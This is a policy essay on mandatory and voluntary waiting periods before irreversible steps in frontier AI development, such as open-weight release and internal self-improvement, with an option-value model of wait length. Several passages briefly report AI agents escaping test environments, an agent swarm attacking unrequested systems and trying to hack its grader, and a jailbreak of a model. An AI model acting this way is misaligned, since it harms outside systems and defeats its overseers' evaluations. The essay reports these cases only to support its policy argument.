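# Notice and waiting periods before hard-to-reverse steps in AI development

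## What a waiting period is, and which steps are hard to undo

A notice-and-delay rule makes an AI developer announce a step before taking it and then wait a fixed time, so that someone outside the company can examine the step, object to it or stop it. Other industries have had such rules for decades. In the United States, firms that plan a large merger or a public sale of new shares must file papers and wait. No American law yet imposes such a wait on AI developers. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A similar rule could cover the start of a training run,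 the publication of a model, or its deployment as an agent that acts in other people's computer systems.

A release from the summer of 2026 helps show what a waiting period would change. On 16 June, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July. Its testers judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model from February. By the time they finished, the weights had been public for 22 days, so it would have been too late to withhold them if the testers had found something alarming.

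Suppose Z.ai had been required to give 30 days' notice and had done so on 16 June, along with a copy of the model. It could not have published before 16 July, and CAISI would have finished eight days before that. But an American rule does not easily bind a company in China, and given these findings, a regulator might well have allowed the release anyway.

Two months later Z.ai tried a wait of its own. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The weights were public by 28 August, according to a German news item (KIberblick, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Even with this delay, CAISI published the US government's assessment on 17 September, about three weeks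 after the weights were public, according to Anthropic's study of the model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

### The five parts of a rule

Every notice-and-delay rule needs a trigger, the step a developer may not take until the wait is over. In the proposed Secure AI Act, a US Senate bill, the trigger is introducing a frontier model into interstate or foreign commerce, according to *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* by the law firm King & Spalding. That wording covers a public launch but seems not to cover a model that a developer keeps for its own staff, which is the case Amodei's proposal addresses.

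A notice requirement also specifies what the developer must state about the step and its known risks, and whether it must provide something to test. Testing access matters because limits on it can leave testers with only preliminary results, even when they have time to work. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, opened its model Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published results on 23 July, before that deadline. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* covers only a selection of tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and its estimate of overall cyber capability comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

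Under the Secure AI Act, the National Security Agency would receive the notice and get access to the model itself. An agency can keep trade secrets and unpatched software flaws confidential. A public notice lets independent researchers object too, but competitors and attackers also learn what the developer plans to do.

People argue most about the length of the wait. Z.ai chose 14 days, as did Anthropic for its internal rule. The Secure AI Act specifies 21 days. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 would have exceeded that by one day if it had started on the day of release.

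What happens when the period expires probably matters more. If nobody has acted by then, either the step goes ahead by default or the developer must hold off until someone approves it. An overworked agency would let everything through under the first default and block everything under the second. The default is tied to stop power, the legal authority to extend the wait or forbid the step. Without stop power, a wait still gives software maintainers time to repair flaws and a company's board time to change its mind, but the decision stays with the developer, whatever outsiders have found.

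### Licences, moratoria, reports and previews

A licence requirement bars a step until a regulator approves it, so a developer that gets no answer may not proceed. If a step stays barred after a waiting period until the regulator approves it, the waiting period is in effect a licence with a timetable. A waiting period can also grow into a licence requirement over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes such a path, in which companies would first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need advance approval, as they already do for rocket launches. Regulators would then use independent tests to decide, at a "release gate", whether a developer may deploy the finished model.

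A moratorium bars every developer from taking the step, however good a case one of them can make. Anthropic's recent decisions bind only Anthropic, which can reverse them. The company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest and paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei opposes a moratorium, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

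A reporting duty gives notice without requiring a wait. California's SB 53 is an example. According to *Frontier AI regulations*, an overview by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the law requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, in many cases within 15 days of discovery. Because an incident report comes after something has gone wrong, it can help with the next step but not the one already taken.

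In a voluntary preview, a developer agrees to show a model to the government early. The US executive order of 2026 set up such a scheme, with access for up to 30 days before release to other partners, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*. In practice, a voluntary preview can work rather like a licence. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes how OpenAI, at the government's request, first gave its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, and released them widely after the administration had given what Axios called a green light.

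### How a frontier model comes about

In pretraining, the first step, a data centre of specialised chips spends weeks or months adjusting the weights until the model predicts its training data, mostly text, very accurately. Belfield noted in 2024 that only a few companies could do this at the frontier, each perhaps once or twice a year, and that a run used a large share of a company's computing power.

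After pretraining, the developer makes the model useful by training it further on worked examples, feedback and practice tasks. This stage can greatly change what the model can do. Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3*, its page for the model, that GLM-5.3 has the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. A rule triggered only by pretraining would not have required Z.ai to give new notice for that increase.

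The company's own staff are usually the first users. Their uses include writing code and running experiments for the next model, which raises the worry about recursive self-improvement, where AI models help build better AI models, which then do the same. Reuters reports that Amodei thinks models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding but may be able to in the near future.

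Developers can widen outsiders' access to a model gradually, a practice known as staged release. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview to selected cyber defenders before others had a comparable model, and that the defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. When the general public gets access, users usually send requests to the company's servers and receive answers, while the company keeps the weights. An open-weight release gives users the weights themselves.

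Deploying a model as an agent means that the developer or a customer connects it to tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's accounts, and it carries out tasks there. This is a different way of using a model more than a final stage, and it can happen early. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers disclosed cases in which agents had got out of test environments and broken into outside systems, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a reposted Wired story.

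| Step | What the developer can undo | What it cannot undo | Who would know today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Stop the run, delete the weights | Money and computing time already spent | The company and its suppliers; governments mainly if the company tells them |
| Further training | Return to an earlier version | Very little, if nobody steals the weights | Company staff |
| Internal use | Switch the model off | Its contribution to the next model | Staff, and any outside evaluators the company admits |
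| Limited access | Close the accounts | What the partners have already learned or built | The partners; the government if someone tells it |
| Public access through servers | Restrict, update or withdraw the model | Harm already done; rivals' reactions | Everyone |
| Open-weight release | Take down the official download | Copies and altered versions in other hands | Everyone sees the release; nobody can follow all the copies |
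| Deployment as an agent | Cut off its access | Actions already taken in other systems, such as leaked data | The developer and the customer; those affected perhaps only afterwards |

The right-hand column shows a difficulty with any rule about the early steps. A regulator can see a public launch, but not a training run or a new internal use unless somebody reports it. Belfield wrote that until recently governments had learned of new frontier models only from public announcements or from companies that chose to notify them. Anthropic has since begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access much like an employee's, but this is one company's decision and has no deadline attached.

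### Three kinds of irreversibility

Publishing a model's weights is physically irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that once people can download the weights, nobody can recall all the existing copies. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* lists 410,074 downloads in one month (one user can download the files many times), 37 compressed versions for cheaper hardware and three versions that others have trained further. A company that hosts its model can monitor use, revoke access, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes that the developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. Watermarks in the weights can help investigators trace a copy, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that a determined person can defeat them.

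Publishing weights can still be right, since it lets people run models privately, adapt them to neglected languages and check them independently. But waiting has value because a developer can publish withheld weights later and can't take back weights it has published. Economists call the gain from keeping such a choice open the option value of waiting. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes open weights itself, argues similarly in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that a model held back now may become less risky later as defences improve.

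Economic irreversibility is less absolute. A developer can abandon a half-finished training run or withdraw a popular product, but it loses the money it has spent and breaks its promises to customers, so it needs a much stronger reason than it would have needed at the start. Anthropic moved its pretraining date before the run began, when a delay meant releasing a product later and rearranging some plans. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had also raised $81 billion from investors less than two weeks before it announced the delay. The same evidence would have been less likely to stop a run that was already half finished. This seems a good reason to give notice before the money is spent where possible, although less is known about a model at that point.

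A step is strategically irreversible when other people or other models respond to it in ways that reversing the step would not undo. Once a launch has shown that something is possible, rivals speed up their own work, and they do not slow down again if the first company withdraws. Internal use has a similar effect inside a single company. If a model has written code and designed experiments for its successor, deleting the model leaves the successor in place. Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to address this effect of internal use. Amodei argues that even a short delay prevents a new model from starting immediately on the next generation. This is true, but if nobody examines the model during the wait, it will make the same contribution two weeks later.

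### Four positions

People who favour compulsory waiting want the law to set a period in which outsiders can examine a step before the developer takes it. Those who favour voluntary review want government testers to see models early and the developer to make the final decision. A third group opposes any compulsory delay because they expect it to do more harm than it prevents. A fourth group thinks a temporary wait is too weak and that the most dangerous steps call for licences, capability limits or outright bans. These groups overlap. Amodei, who proposed the 60-to-90-day period, also wants to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, as Ortutay reports.

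Some of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve itself. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* calls using AI to design better AI the biggest question in the current debate over slowing down. If recursive self-improvement is close, internal use is the step to worry about, and a rule that starts at public release comes too late. Sceptics doubt that it is close. Scientific American quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who wrote that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". If the sceptics are right, open-weight release remains the clearest case for a waiting period, and for most other steps it may be enough that the developer can withdraw a hosted model.

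The rest of the disagreement is more practical. It concerns whether testers can find anything important in a few weeks, whether an agency with the power to stop a company would dare to use it when billions are at stake, and how much a wait achieves when a foreign rival with no duty to give notice can publish a similar model in the meantime.

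## The case for compulsory waiting periods

Supporters of a legal waiting period think that even a careful AI developer in a close race cannot hold back for long unless its rivals do too. For example, Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days but, in the same essay, committed his own company, Anthropic, to only 14. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer period without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. That may be a fair criticism of Amodei, but companies' reluctance to act unless their competitors do is also the usual argument for making a rule compulsory.

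### Amodei's speed limit

The 60- to 90-day wait would apply only to using a new model to improve its successors. The rule would not stop a company from testing the model or even selling access to it in the meantime.

Amodei arrives at this rule because he finds recursive self-improvement hard to define, in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). AI companies have for years used models for dull jobs such as writing code that filters training data. A future model might instead build its successor with no human intervention or understanding, which Amodei thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt. A law has to draw a line somewhere between the two. A waiting period sets that line by the model's age, so nobody has to measure how much of the research the model is doing. Somebody still has to judge whether a new model is "significantly"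 more capable than the last, since only such models would have to wait.

Under a 60-day rule, a company that finished a model on 1 March could not use it to start developing its successor until 30 April. Until then, its researchers would keep working with the previous model. According to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction without shutting it down. But in Lifland's modelling, a 60- to 90-day wait delays the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

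A "qualified agency" could lengthen the period substantially. If it did nothing, the company could apparently go ahead when the period ended. The government would also have a separate power to block commercial releases, and internal training and use, where the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for a power to stop, or at least discourage, companies from deploying models with a serious risk of catastrophe. The November essay explicitly includes activity inside the company, where a regulator currently sees very little.

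Other parts of the proposal would give outsiders a role during the waiting period. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check whether each company's safety practices worked as described. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with the new law.

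Amodei also discusses slowing development by limiting the computing power that companies may spend on AI research, or by blocking models that become more capable without becoming correspondingly safer. He prefers the second approach because it rewards companies for building safer technology, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He suggests that new legislation could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted.

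Amodei's reasons for acting now come mostly from an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The swarm did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar one could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

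He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could use the extra time to study these behaviours directly. This is a better argument for waiting than a general appeal to caution, because it includes what researchers would learn.

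Amodei runs Anthropic, which the rule would bind. A delay that applied to everyone would slow Anthropic, but it would also stop competitors from overtaking it while it waited. Opponents accuse the company of seeking regulation that suits it. Investors did not seem to mind the announcement, as Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day.

Compulsory waiting periods have some support from people with different interests. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI. Anthropic had invited METR in, but METR drew its own conclusions from internal data and staff interviews. In the *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools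 for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the tools to be ready but did not yet ask for a slowdown, so the letter supports the power to impose a wait more than it supports any particular length.

### What Anthropic has done without a law

Anthropic's 14-day wait starts when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, and it covers only research that aims to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that safety and security work may still use the new model. Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments that it has not made permanent. The exemption for safety and security work makes sense, because the company can't test a model it can't use, but it also leaves Anthropic's managers to decide what counts as safety work. Better methods for getting a model to follow instructions, for example, make it safer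 in some ways and more useful in others.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how closely the model's behaviour matches what people intend. Anthropic will wait longer if progress is unsatisfactory by January. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, given that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

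Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Reuters. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others. The number of fixes shows that there was work to do, but not how serious the issues were or how many the company would have fixed anyway.

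Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block harmful requests, were not good enough for more capable models. Separately, it restricted its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. In both cases the company held back after someone found a problem, as a waiting period would require.

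These episodes are decent evidence that a leading company can stop for weeks and survive, but weaker evidence for a compulsory rule, because Anthropic chose the dates itself and outsiders had no formal chance to object. A company with less money or a smaller lead might have chosen differently.

### Review before release, notice before training

In *Check Before Launch* (August 2026), a paper from the centrist Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton argues that the United States should vet frontier models before they reach the public, as it does cars, medicines and nuclear technology. A model that failed the review could not be sold. The case for making this review compulsory has little to do with AI improving itself. Sexton accepts that most developers are responsible and cooperative, but any of them can leave a voluntary scheme.

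Sexton's best evidence is a case in which the government acted without a proper procedure. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive against Anthropic's model Fable 5, which in effect suspended access to the model worldwide. Another company had discovered a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, and told officials who had not been involved in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or saying what had changed to make the model safe. Sexton doubts that officials would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way, though it had similar capabilities.

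So the government could already stop a model, and Sexton writes that a standing veto over releases "is already the status quo". He wants an independent evaluation before launch, with the reasons made public as far as practicable. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Decisions to block or release a model would be time-bound and, where possible, reversible. The memo does not specify a number of days or what happens when the reviewer is late. Under the definitions used here, it describes a licence more than a waiting period, though a licence with a deadline would be close to a waiting period.

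Sexton considers two possible reviewers. CAISI could work with classified information more easily, but a future White House might use it to punish companies it disliked. Private auditors licensed by the government might be faster and harder to politicise. But the companies they audit would pay them, and they could end up approving plans without real scrutiny.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, takes the second route. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model even during development. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before the public gets a model, whether to block it. A waiting period would add a fixed time for deciding whether to use the Secretary's power.

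Belfield would start earlier, with notice of a planned training run. When this notice was expanded into a risk assessment, the developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear plant operators prepare. It would cover the expected capabilities, the risks, the protection of the weights and the testing plans. Outside assessors could comment on it or carry out the risk assessment themselves. If a regulator still could not be confident that the risks were low enough, the run should not go ahead.

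Belfield expects the extra burden to be small because companies already plan such runs carefully and assess their risks. This seems right for the paperwork, but waiting for approval may be a larger burden, since expensive chips may stand idle while a regulator decides.

The rule would apply above a threshold of computing power, because nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists. Inspectors could look for secret training runs by sending coded challenges to random chips in large data centres. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. Companies that refused to take part would lose access to the most advanced chips. The proposal assumes that frontier training will continue to need huge, visible concentrations of hardware, and Belfield acknowledges that it would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed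 that.

### The option value of waiting

The economic argument for delay comes from two papers about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered development that would permanently destroy a natural area whose value was uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

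For example, suppose a road is worth 10, and the forest in its way is worth either 18 or nothing, with equal chances. The forest is worth 9 on average, so a planner who goes by the averages builds the road. But a year's study, at a cost of 1, would reveal the forest's true value. The planner would then keep the forest if it is worth 18 and otherwise build the road for 10. That averages 14, or 13 after paying for the study, which is 3 more than building at once. The gain comes from being able to act on the study's findings, which the planner could not do after felling the forest.

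Not every irreversible step should wait. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) says that a business should invest when deferring would cost more than the information it would gain is worth. In the forest example, a study that cost 5 would not be worth doing. Waiting is also pointless if nobody will learn anything in the meantime, as the OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* states. Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 for the same reason.

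Economists later disagreed about how far the result extends. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain that the original papers established it for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise linearly. Some later work found that it often failed when a decision-maker could choose how much to invest. Narain and colleagues argue that it holds widely in those cases too, with exceptions they consider special.

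The dispute hardly matters for open-weight release, because a developer either publishes the weights or does not. It matters more for the size of a training run or the number of users to admit, where a developer can take a smaller step and learn from it. Taking a small step is sometimes the best way to learn, and much better than simply waiting.

### How many days?

A simple calculation can turn this argument into a waiting period in days. Let p be the chance that a new AI model has a serious flaw, and H the irreversible harm, in dollars, that the flaw would cause. Let q be the chance that finding the flaw stops the step. Waiting costs c dollars a day. If there is a flaw, the chance that testers find it within T days is 1 - exp(-kT), where k is their daily rate of discovery. This chance rises quickly at first and then levels off.

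The expected gain from waiting T days, after the cost of the delay, is

pqH(1 - exp(-kT)) - cT.

One more day brings in pqHk exp(-kT), which falls as time passes, because the testers have probably already found whatever they are going to find. It costs c, which stays the same. The best moment to stop waiting is when the two are equal, so

T = (1/k) ln(pqHk/c).

If pqHk is below c, even the first day costs more than it brings in, and the best wait is zero.

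Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance of a serious flaw, which would cause $100 billion in irreversible harm, and a 50% chance that finding it would stop the step. Testers find such a flaw at a constant rate, after 30 days on average, and delay costs $10 million a day. The first day of waiting then prevents about $33 million in expected harm. The best wait lasts until that daily benefit falls to $10 million, which takes 30 × ln(3.33), or about 36 days.

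| Wait | Chance of finding an existing flaw | Expected harm avoided | Cost of delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37% | $373 million | $140 million | $233 million |
| 36 days | 70% | $699 million | $360 million | $339 million |
| 60 days | 86% | $865 million | $600 million | $265 million |
| 90 days | 95% | $950 million | $900 million | $50 million |

Getting the length of the waiting period somewhat wrong does not matter very much here. A 14-day wait gives over two thirds of the best possible gain, and a 60-day wait gives more than three quarters. The gain disappears at about 96 days.

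If the developer could avert 80% of the harm by withdrawing the model, only $20 billion of the harm would be irreversible. The first day of waiting would then be worth $6.7 million, and the best waiting period would be zero. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if withdrawal would avert less than 70% of the harm. Withdrawal may well avert more than that for a model that the company runs on its own servers, but less for one whose weights are public.

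People may disagree about what belongs in H. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. For the formula, H should include only the harm that withdrawing the model would not prevent. If an agent leaks data in its first hour, the harm from that leak belongs in H even if the company can switch the agent off an hour later.

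The power to act matters just as much. If q falls from 50% to 10%, perhaps because the testers can only write to the company, the best wait is again zero, and it stays at zero until q exceeds 15%. In this model, notice therefore does little good without the power to act, however good the testers are. But q depends on more than legal authority. Anthropic held models back without being ordered to, and a regulator that has the authority may be afraid to use it.

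The best length of wait also depends on how fast the testers work. If they needed 100 days on average, no wait would be worthwhile on these numbers, because the delay would cost more than their findings were worth. If they needed only 15, the best wait would fall to about 28 days and the net gain would rise to about $565 million. Sexton wants to increase CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year. If the extra money doubled the speed of testing, the added gain from a single such model would cover the increase, but nobody knows whether it would have that effect.

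The formula can also produce Amodei's figures. With everything else unchanged, the best wait is 60 days if H is about $220 billion and 90 days if H is about $600 billion. In September he estimated the damage from a hostile swarm at "hundreds of billions of dollars". The agreement is only suggestive, because the other numbers are invented and some of that damage might be repairable, but his proposal is not excessive for the danger he describes.

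### Why a company would choose a shorter wait

A company and a legislature would put different values into the same formula. If a flawed model caused $100 billion of damage, other people would bear most of it, so H is smaller for the company than for the legislature. Liability law narrows the gap, but a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

A developer that waits alone loses more than the public does, because it loses customers to its rivals. Those customers still have a model to use, so the public loses only the benefit of having a better one sooner, though that benefit may be large in medicine, for example.

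A rule that made rivals wait too would remove much of the competitive loss. In the invented example, a company would choose to wait two weeks if it lost about $21 million a day by waiting alone, but 60 days if everyone waited and it lost $4.5 million a day. Amodei can therefore consistently recommend one period for the industry and adopt another for Anthropic, though either could still be the wrong length. The strongest reason for compulsion is that companies can afford to wait longer when their rivals must also wait, and this holds even if every company is honest about the risks.

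### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most important omission is rivals that the law doesn't cover. If a foreign developer publishes an equally dangerous model on day 20, an American company that waits until day 36 prevents much less harm than the formula assumes. But the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, in part because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. The net effect depends on how close the rival is and how much it relies on American work.

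The formula also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the agency wrongly stopped 1% of harmless models, at a loss of $20 billion each time. The expected cost would be $196 million per model reviewed, more than half the net gain from the 36-day wait. This is a good reason to have an appeal procedure and to let a company fix a suspected flaw and try again.

A fixed period stays the same length whatever testers learn. In the example, if 36 days of thorough testing reveal no serious flaw, the chance that one exists falls from 2% to about 0.6%, and extending the wait would be hard to justify. If the testers had spent those 36 days asking for access, the chance would still be 2%. An agency with discretion to lengthen the period, as Amodei proposes, should therefore consider how much testing has been done as well as how many days have passed.

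Waiting has some benefits even when nobody finds a flaw. Software maintainers can repair weaknesses before a model that exploits them spreads, and safety researchers gain time to catch up. Gaining time is a large part of the purpose of Amodei's internal wait, since he wants to slow the whole loop in which one model helps build the next. The formula doesn't count these benefits, so it understates the case for an internal wait.

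Lastly, H must be in dollars, but people disagree about what dollar value to put on many deaths, let alone on humanity losing control of its future. In the example, every tenfold increase in H adds 69 days to the best wait, so harm of $10 trillion would justify waiting about 174 days. But this assumes that testers would find any flaw given enough time. Some flaws may appear only after release, or only in more capable models, and more testing beforehand would not reveal them.

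## The case for voluntary review with no power to block

Supporters of voluntary review think a government can get most of the benefit of a waiting period by asking developers for one. Security agencies see a powerful model early and can warn the people who maintain vulnerable software, but the developer decides when to release the model. A regulator that is short of staff or has fallen out with the company therefore can't hold up a harmless product. The United States adopted this approach in June 2026, so there are now six months of evidence to judge it by, although the government has kept much of that evidence secret.

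### The order of 2 June

The administration was already testing some models by agreement. In early May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, a sharp change from its earlier emphasis on rapid innovation, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump planned to sign a broad executive order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. His former AI czar, David Sacks, and other technology leaders had reportedly called him, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the abandoned draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before its wider release. Industry leaders had reportedly pressed for 14 days, according to The Record.

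Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to design a framework with AI developers within 60 days. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

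The order sets a maximum of thirty days and no minimum, so a developer that gave the NSA three days would still comply. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be long before the public gets it. A company that already planned to release first to a few partners is delayed by at most a month, and by less if it would have spent that month on its own testing.

The director of the NSA decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of advanced cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is covered only if it is also good at hacking. That may not matter much, since the most capable general models tend to be good at both. Internal use is a bigger gap. The order ties the timing of review to release, so a company can use a new model in its own research for months before anyone in government sees it.

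The order also lets companies ignore the framework. Nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. If a company takes part and the testers find something alarming, the order gives the testers no power to extend the wait or forbid the release, so the release goes ahead by default when the wait ends.

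### What early sight can achieve without a veto

The administration's main reason for omitting a veto is speed. In the order's opening, it attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. In September, after a series of attacks by AI agents, Trump again defended light regulation by citing competition with China (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*).

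But much of the order is about defending computers, where a veto matters less. Suppose the NSA finds in the first week that a new model can break into software that many hospitals use. The order creates a clearinghouse to confirm such flaws and coordinate repairs. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. If the software's maintainers finish a repair by day 20 and hospitals install it by day 30, the model's release does less harm, even without a delay. Many organisations install updates late, so a month will protect only some of them.

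For flaws in the model itself, the benefit of review depends on how developers respond to what testers find. With the invented numbers from the previous section, 30 days of testing would find 63% of serious flaws, and the delay would cost $300 million. The wait is then worthwhile if the developer averts the harm, by fixing the model or holding it back, in at least 24% of the cases where testers find a serious flaw. If the review overlaps with the company's own testing, so that delay costs only $3 million a day, the threshold falls to 7%. A developer that does not want to be responsible for a catastrophe could easily exceed either threshold without being forced to.

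On the same numbers, 30 days is better than 90. If developers act on half of the findings, the shorter period raises the net gain from $50 million to $332 million, which is close to the best possible. Someone who thinks a flawed model could do $600 billion of irreversible damage would prefer 90 days.

The case for voluntary review is weaker if careful developers volunteer and careless ones don't, because the reviewed models are then less likely to be dangerous than the unreviewed ones. If the chance of a serious flaw in a volunteer's model were 1% instead of 2%, and the cost of delay stayed the same, developers would have to act on at least 47% of the findings to make the wait worthwhile. The review would also do nothing about models that developers don't submit.

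Voluntary review has two other advantages. An agency without the power to block models can't stop a harmless one by mistake. Developers also have less to fear from showing the agency a worrying model, so it may learn more. This second advantage disappears if a developer believes the government can stop the release by some other means.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not disclose the contents or say when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*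 (Forlini, 2026). Companies that were not invited received no official information, and Semafor pointed out that they might have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms.

Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relied on unnamed people who knew about the meetings. They described a framework for closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, without a clear definition of either. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them.

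Employees' access would also be limited, although Axios does not specify whose employees. If the limit applies to the developer's own staff, the review would slow internal use a little, which is not an aim of the order itself. If it applies only to government staff, it is an ordinary precaution against theft.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public form as possible. Testers then examine roughly what users will get, which makes their findings more relevant. But by then the company has spent most of the money and may have promised customers a release date, so it will be less willing to make large changes.

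The framework excludes open models, though the order does not. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it should restrict open models once developers have released them. This is realistic for released models, but a preview would be most valuable for open models before release, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. In a court filing, Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit organisation, cites an article by Mark MacCarthy that calls for the review to apply to open-weight models too. The government may have thought that a voluntary American scheme could not reach the strongest open models, which come from China, but that would not explain why the framework excludes American ones.

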